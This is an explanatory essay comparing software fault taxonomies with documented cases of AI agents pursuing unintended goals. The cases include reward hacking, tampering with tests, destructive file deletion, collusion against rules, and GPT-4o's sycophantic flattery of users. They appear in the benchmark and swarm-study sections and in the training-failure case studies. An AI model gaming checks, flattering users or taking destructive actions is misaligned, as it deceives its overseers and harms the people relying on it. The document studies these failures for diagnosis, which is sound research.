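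### What practitioners missed

To check the taxonomy, the researchers surveyed 145 practitioners recruited from the projects' contributors and from online forums. Of these, 83.8% said that it covered the faults they had encountered. (No whole number of people out of 145 gives that percentage, so some probably skipped the question.) The average rating for relevance was 3.97 out of 5.

This is good evidence that the categories are familiar to people who build agents, but weaker evidence that the taxonomy is complete. Fewer than half of the participants (47.8%) had worked with agents for a year or more, and many came from the same projects as the faults. A developer whose agent had cheated might also have seen this as a problem with the model rather than a fault in the system.

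Several of the additions participants suggested concerned coordination between agents and the difficulty of observing what agents do. One respondent proposed "semantic failures". Programmers usually apply "semantic" to something that is valid in form but wrong in meaning, so the deleted file could count as an example. The suggestion points to a gap in the taxonomy, since most of the existing types concern form, settings or compatibility. But a single suggestion is little evidence that practitioners want a category for unintended goals.

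### Why the repositories contain few goals

The sample reflects the makeup of the 40 projects. Frameworks account for 234 of the 385 faults (61%), libraries for 75, tools for 39 and finished applications for only 37 (10%). A framework is a kit for building agents of any kind. Its developers don't decide whether an agent should tidy a build cache or answer customers' emails, so they have few opportunities to give it the wrong goal. Those mistakes occur in applications, many of which are private.

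The filters reduce the chances further, much as the bug-report filters did in the 2020 study. The researchers excluded requests for new features, users' own mistakes and problems that developers could not reproduce. Excluding irreproducible problems matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because a language model can respond differently each time. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 100, a developer who repeats the task 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer may then reasonably close the report as irreproducible.

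The sample could also miss rare types of fault by chance. A type that made up 0.5% of the 13,602 items would account for about 68 of them, but a random sample of 385 would still have a 15% chance of containing none.

A more basic limit is that the language model is trained outside the agent framework. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to alter the tests. The reward function is in the company's training system, so changing an agent framework can't correct it. The framework's developers can only add a warning to the prompt, block access to the tests or switch to another model. If they changed the default model, Shah and colleagues might record the root cause as *wrong default components*, which includes a default model that doesn't suit the intended work. The record would then omit the bad reward.

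Issue reports can nevertheless contain plenty of information about unwanted behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports from GitHub issues and two discussion sites. A language model labelled each report by what the agent had done, and a report could have more than one label. "Overeagerness" applies to 43.4%, destructive actions to 17.2%, reward hacking to 6.0% and tampering with tests to 1.2%. The reports are unverified and were collected by searching for misbehaviour, so these shares don't measure how often agents misbehave. But the reports make it harder to argue that bug trackers lack such cases. Researchers' findings there depend heavily on whether they look for defective code or unwanted behaviour.

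### Classifying what agents do

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified the behaviour of systems in which several agents divide up a task, for example with one writing a program and another reviewing it. It used *traces*, the records of what the agents wrote and did during a run.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version in which human experts examined five frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. The collection later grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which a language model labelled, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The 14 kinds of failure fall under three headings: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. "Misalignment" here means that agents fail to work together properly, not that their goals differ from what the developers intended.

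Two of the failure modes are similar to having an unintended goal. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes *disobey task specification* as a failure to keep to the task's constraints or requirements, and *task derailment* as deviation from the intended goal. Either could apply to a run in which all the code worked.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the scheme to classify failures in its own agents' runs. Disobeyed task specifications made up 11.8% and task derailment 7.4%. Inter-agent misalignment as a whole accounted for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%, which leaves about 44% for system design. These shares depend on the agents, the tasks and the edition of the taxonomy. *Maat* (2026), which maps some of the modes to its own safeguards, omits their frequencies because the percentages differ between revisions.

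The labels also cover failures that have nothing to do with goals. An agent disobeys the specification if it ignores an instruction in order to finish sooner, but also if it forgets the instruction, misunderstands it or lacks the skill to follow it. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent still have the skills for the intended task. The 11.8% share is therefore an upper limit on deliberate-looking disobedience in those runs, and the true share could be much lower.

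*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy for teams in which each agent holds private information. It includes "collusion against the mechanism" and finds no counterpart for it among Cemri and colleagues' 14 modes. A classification concerned mainly with breakdowns could easily miss this problem, because agents that cooperate smoothly to get around a rule are coordinating well.

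### Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the company averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

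OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. All the models faced the same scenarios, so a loophole in a task cannot by itself explain a difference this large. Much of the cause must be in the models, and so probably in how the companies trained them. A study of framework repositories cannot examine the models.

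The result is in some tension with a conclusion by Cemri and colleagues. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as arguing that better models would not be enough to remove all 14 kinds of failure, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly organised group. Both findings can be true, since a better model may cheat less when it works alone and still do badly in a team whose members withhold information from one another.

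Experiments with groups of agents show that behaviour can change without any change to the code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any earlier work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

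The share of agents that cheated rose from 33% to 94% because the text they had read changed, so the program has no faulty line that explains the difference. One could still call the shared record a design fault and stop agents from seeing one another's rejected work. That repair would be sensible, but it would not explain why a third of the agents cheated when the record was empty.

Organisations and researchers use different standards for what counts as cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the set scope or breaks an explicit rule. NIST, the US standards agency, has a category called *solution contamination*, in which an agent solves a test using information the test's designers did not intend to provide. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating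 its intent.

The first standard compares behaviour with a written specification. The other two compare it with what people intended, so they can cover a shortcut nobody thought to forbid, but they require someone to judge the intention. Efroni warns that people and language models can both be unreliable at detecting such shortcuts. The proposed solution is to plant known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can check whether an agent has used one. This works well for those loopholes but cannot count exploits of loopholes the testers didn't plant.

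### Recording the deleted file

How an engineer should classify the build-cache run depends on why the agent deleted the file. Three possible explanations follow, but the test report does not establish which is correct.

| Explanation | Shah and colleagues | Cemri and colleagues | Test for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool wrongly listed the file as unused | A code fault, such as a type handling error | Possibly no suitable mode | Not cheating, if the testers notice the tool's error |
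| The prompt said only "free up space" | No suitable fault type | Perhaps *fail to ask for clarification* | Cheating only if the testers judge by intent |
| The prompt protected files in use, but the model ignored it | A symptom, with no suitable fault type | *Disobey task specification* | Cheating |

The code taxonomy works best in the case of the faulty tool, because the agent followed its instructions and fixing the tool solves the problem. Someone who classified only the agent's behaviour might blame the model for a mistake in ordinary code.

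If the prompt said only "free up space", the omission is a specification fault under the 2004 definitions. Shah and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for it. Cemri and colleagues' scheme includes agents that proceed despite an ambiguity. That describes this run reasonably well, but it places the responsibility on the agent instead of the person who wrote the prompt.

The cheating tests are best at detecting the case in which the model ignored a clear instruction. In the 2004 vocabulary, however, they detect a failure, not the fault that caused it. Cemri and colleagues' label, "disobeyed the task specification", has the same limitation because it describes the event that needs explaining. The cause might be a training reward that gave points for freeing space and took none away for deleting other people's files. Thomas and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy calls this a *suboptimal reward function*,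 but an engineer could use that label only with access to the reward. Alternatively, the model might have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. As with the driving agents at the red light, a tester can't tell which from the behaviour alone. The company that trained the model could start by checking how its reward function scores the same run.

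## Four training failures classified under each taxonomy

OpenAI has described three of its own training runs that went wrong, including the reward it used in each. These runs produced a language model that wrote obscene text, an agent that never finished its boat race in a video game, and a chatbot that flattered its users. In a fourth case, academic researchers set up a game to test whether an agent would learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. All four accounts include a likely cause, so an engineer can try to classify the failures under each taxonomy and standard.

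### The reversed sign

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations at a time (*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019). A second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. A penalty kept the text close to what the original GPT-2 would have written, which discouraged gibberish.

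While reorganising the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people rated worst. Their instructions were to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

Reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. OpenAI's explanation is brief. It makes sense if "the reward" means the rating and the penalty combined, so that the penalty's sign changed twice. Suppose the intended score is the rating minus 0.1 times the text's distance from ordinary GPT-2 output:

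| Text | Rating | Distance | Intended score | Whole score reversed | Penalty reversed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 3 | 10 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Obscene | −5 | 10 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 200 | −21 | 21 | −19 |

With only the whole score reversed, gibberish wins. With the penalty reversed again, the winner is fluent obscenity.

The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. The accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), suggests that anyone rating the text should have been able to stop the run, as workers in Toyota's factories can halt production by pulling a cord. Neither account describes the repair, but presumably someone corrected the sign and retrained the model.

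### The boat that never finished

Most people understand the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the company assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for agents that play racing games.

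The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It went round in a large circle, timing its laps to hit them just as they returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

Clark and Amodei don't say how anyone noticed the problem. The agent was outscoring people, so the score can't have revealed it, and someone probably watched the agent play. They don't report a fix, but they suggest letting agents learn from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games. They think a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

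DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward. If these points had been based on potentials, like those for the cleaning robot and its charger, the boat would have gained nothing by circling. For example, if three places in the lagoon have potentials of 2, 5 and 3, a lap that starts and ends at the first place earns (5 − 2) + (3 − 5) + (2 − 3) = 0 points, ignoring discounting.

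This would have been only a partial repair. OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing, so someone would still have had to add one.

### The flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

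For example, this could happen if the primary signal gave an honest reply 0.7 points and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings gave the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply gets the higher combined score once user ratings have more than about 43% of the weight, even though each signal's scores for the two replies are unchanged. OpenAI does not give the real weights.

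OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It says changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial on its own. A few days earlier, the company said in a statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. After monitoring the released model for two days, the company concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model's behaviour was not what it had expected.

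That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This stopped most of the unwanted behaviour without correcting the reward. For later updates, OpenAI planned to test for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when metrics were good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

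### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels like these, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

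The researchers noticed this because they had designed the test to reveal it. They also estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident, which is common. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, while a baseline agent did so in 55.5%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the small difference. A tester who saw only the 59.1% might think the agent was looking for coins and often failing to reach them.

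When Langosco and colleagues put a coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Adding more such levels made them more likely still.

### Where each failure fits

Some of these taxonomies cover only cars or agents built around someone else's language model, and none of the systems here is either. The table therefore ignores scope and shows which definitions in each taxonomy would fit a comparable failure in a system that the taxonomy covers. For the three ISO documents, that system is a vehicle in which the failure could hurt someone. "Doubtful" marks a placement that a reasonable engineer could reject.

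| Scheme | Reversed sign | CoastRunners | GPT-4o | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humbatova and colleagues | *Wrong loss function calculation*. The code departed from the plan. | *Wrong selection of loss function*. The game's score did not express the aim. | *Wrong selection of loss function* (doubtful). Each signal was reasonable on its own. | *Unbalanced training data* (doubtful). The coin was always on the right. |
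| Nikanjam and colleagues | *Wrong update rule* (doubtful). The bug turned updates the wrong way. | None. They set reward design aside. | None. They removed the categories for training data. |
| Thomas and colleagues | *Suboptimal reward function* (doubtful). No type covers a miscoded reward. | *Suboptimal reward function*. Circling earned more than racing. | *Suboptimal reward function*. The signals had unsuitable weights. | *Non-random starting state* (doubtful). The levels varied, but the coin's position did not. |
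| Shah and colleagues, 2026 | *Implementation defect*. The program's logic was wrong. | None. The code worked. | No fault type. The behaviour resembles a symptom, *role deviation*. | None. The code worked. |
| ISO 26262 | *Systematic fault*. The code did not match the design. | None. Nothing malfunctioned. | *Systematic fault* (doubtful). A written guideline discouraged sycophancy. | None. Nothing malfunctioned. |
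| ISO 21448 | None. ISO 26262 covers it. | *Insufficiency of specification*. The reward left out finishing. | *Insufficiency of specification* (doubtful). The wanted behaviour was written down elsewhere. | *Insufficiency of specification* (doubtful). It fits if the data requirements left out other coin positions. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | *Systematic error*. The bug was in a training program. | *Functional insufficiency* (doubtful). The free preview names no class for rewards. | *Functional insufficiency* (doubtful). The free preview names no class for rewards. | *Dataset insufficiency*. The training levels had a gap. |

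The coding error fits only some of the taxonomies, though one might expect it to fit almost all of them. The other placements are mostly as expected, with a wrong objective fitting only where a category concerns specifications or reward design, and a wrongly learned goal counting, if at all, as a problem with training data or performance.

The reversed sign fits clearly into four of the seven schemes, and ISO 21448 leaves it out only because another standard covers it. The two reinforcement learning taxonomies handle it worst, even though it is a fault in a reinforcement learning program. Simple algorithms multiply each update by the reward, so a reversed reward moves the parameters in the opposite direction. An engineer could call that a wrong update rule under Nikanjam and colleagues' taxonomy, but the update code was correct. That taxonomy also keeps the loss-function branch of the 2020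 taxonomy, so the fault could be classified as a wrong loss calculation. In Thomas and colleagues' taxonomy, the closest label is the one that also fits the boat. Either team might instead have discarded the case as a common programming error.

As expected, all the clear placements for the two cases with wrong objectives, CoastRunners and GPT-4o, are in categories about the choice of loss, the reward function or the specification. Humbatova and colleagues' definition of a wrongly selected loss includes the use of a predefined loss function, which describes OpenAI's reliance on CoastRunners' own score quite well.

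GPT-4o is harder to classify than the boat because OpenAI had written down the behaviour it wanted. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. If the reward signals are an attempt to implement the Model Spec, they departed from a written requirement, which suggests a systematic fault. If the signals are themselves the specification, the specification was insufficient. OpenAI calls finishing the boat race an "informal goal" and mentions no written requirement that the reward could have violated.

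The update also had several possible causes. Shah and colleagues' 2026 study assigns each fault one type, one symptom and one root cause. That works for a missing package but is awkward for several changes that each looked beneficial and did harm only when combined.

For CoinRun, the categories concern the training levels, the starting state or the data requirements. A reader could not learn from any of them that the agent ran to the end of the level. It is even debatable whether the agent had a fault. In the original game the coin is always at the end, so an agent that runs to the right does everything the game requires. It fails only if somebody expects it to look for the coin elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues state that expectation by naming the coin as the intended objective, but a team that had only the 2018 game might never have written it down.

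### A bug and a mismatch in the same project

OpenAI's work on GPT-2 included a wrong objective as well as the reversed sign, and the researchers described the two quite differently. They also trained the model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. People again picked the best of four samples, with instructions that told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying.

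The model trained on 60,000 of these comparisons learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 98% of the time when summarising news articles and 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 29 accurate for news and 26 for Reddit. The raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit, but the researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better.

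*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls the reversed sign a "bug" and describes the copying as a "mismatch" between the quality the researchers wanted and what people evaluated. The researchers suspect that the raters wanted to work quickly and found copying easy to check. Both problems made the model learn something the researchers did not want. If the two descriptions had been reports in a code repository, a search for "bug" would have found only the one about the reversed sign.

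Changing the instructions might have helped, but a complete fix would have been harder than correcting a sign error. The raters would also have had to follow the new instructions carefully, and the researchers already found it hard to control the quality of ratings collected during training.

### The objection that these are all data or loss faults

A software engineer might object that a fault taxonomy doesn't need a category for unintended goals, because it is supposed to classify causes and the causes here already have names. OpenAI's three systems had a bad reward, which serves here as the loss function, and the CoinRun agent had bad training data. By this argument, the extra category would only describe the result again in vaguer language.

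Langosco and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. Putting coins in random places in 2% of the levels greatly improved their agents, with no change to the reward or the algorithm. They also point out that the coin and the end of the level predicted the reward equally well during training. The training levels therefore didn't distinguish between the two goals, and the agent was bound to go wrong unless its built-in biases happened to favour coins.

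The objection is mostly right about repairs, since an engineer who recorded "unbalanced training data" for CoinRun would know to move the coin in some training levels. But the same data fault can produce very different behaviours, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

Langosco and colleagues give the example of a small maze where the start and goal stay the same throughout training. If the goal later moves, an agent may go straight to where it used to be. If the start moves, an agent that has memorised its route may get stuck. In both cases, the training data lacks variety and the agent fails to reach the goal. To tell the two failures apart, the researchers calculated the probability that each path came from an agent pursuing a goal rather than one following a fixed set of reactions. The probability was 0.9999 when the agent went to the old goal and 0.0674 when it got stuck. The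 researchers admit that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The difference can affect how much harm a fault does. In their 2022 work on goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Doing nothing or moving at random in this environment usually earns a reward of 0 or 1. When the researchers instead replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and its reward became increasingly negative, even though it could observe its rewards. "Not enough variety in training" describes both failures, but a team deciding which to fix first would want to know that in the second, the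 agent had followed the wrong bot.

Bad data can also be hard to recognise before noticing the unintended goal. In another of their experiments, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster hit it. It could also collect shields, which protected it but earned no points. The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

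That agent's training did contain the information it needed, because it had earned points for apples and never for shields. Lengthening the training episodes from 25 steps to 100 solved the problem, so the objector can still call this a data fault. But an episode length of 25 steps isn't obviously wrong, and the researchers could tell it was too short only because they saw what the agent did when the monsters had gone.

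The amount of data needed also depends on what the agent is inclined to learn. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they instead placed it at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, changing 2% of the levels had made a big difference. The agent's built-in biases therefore explain part of the failure, along with the gap in the data.

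One repair in *CoinRun* left the reward and the original training levels unchanged. It used a different learning algorithm and let the agent keep learning on the test levels, without any information about the reward there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. The extra levels contained no information about which goal was correct, though one could describe them as better data.

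"Bad reward", by contrast, is too broad, because it covers failures whose repairs have little in common. OpenAI needed to correct a sign in one case, reward a boat for finishing the race in another, and reconsider the balance between several signals in the third.

Several descriptions of an agent's goal can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. They needed this extra experiment to establish that "it learned to move right" is a good description of what the agent did. But a second component used in the agent's training, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall.
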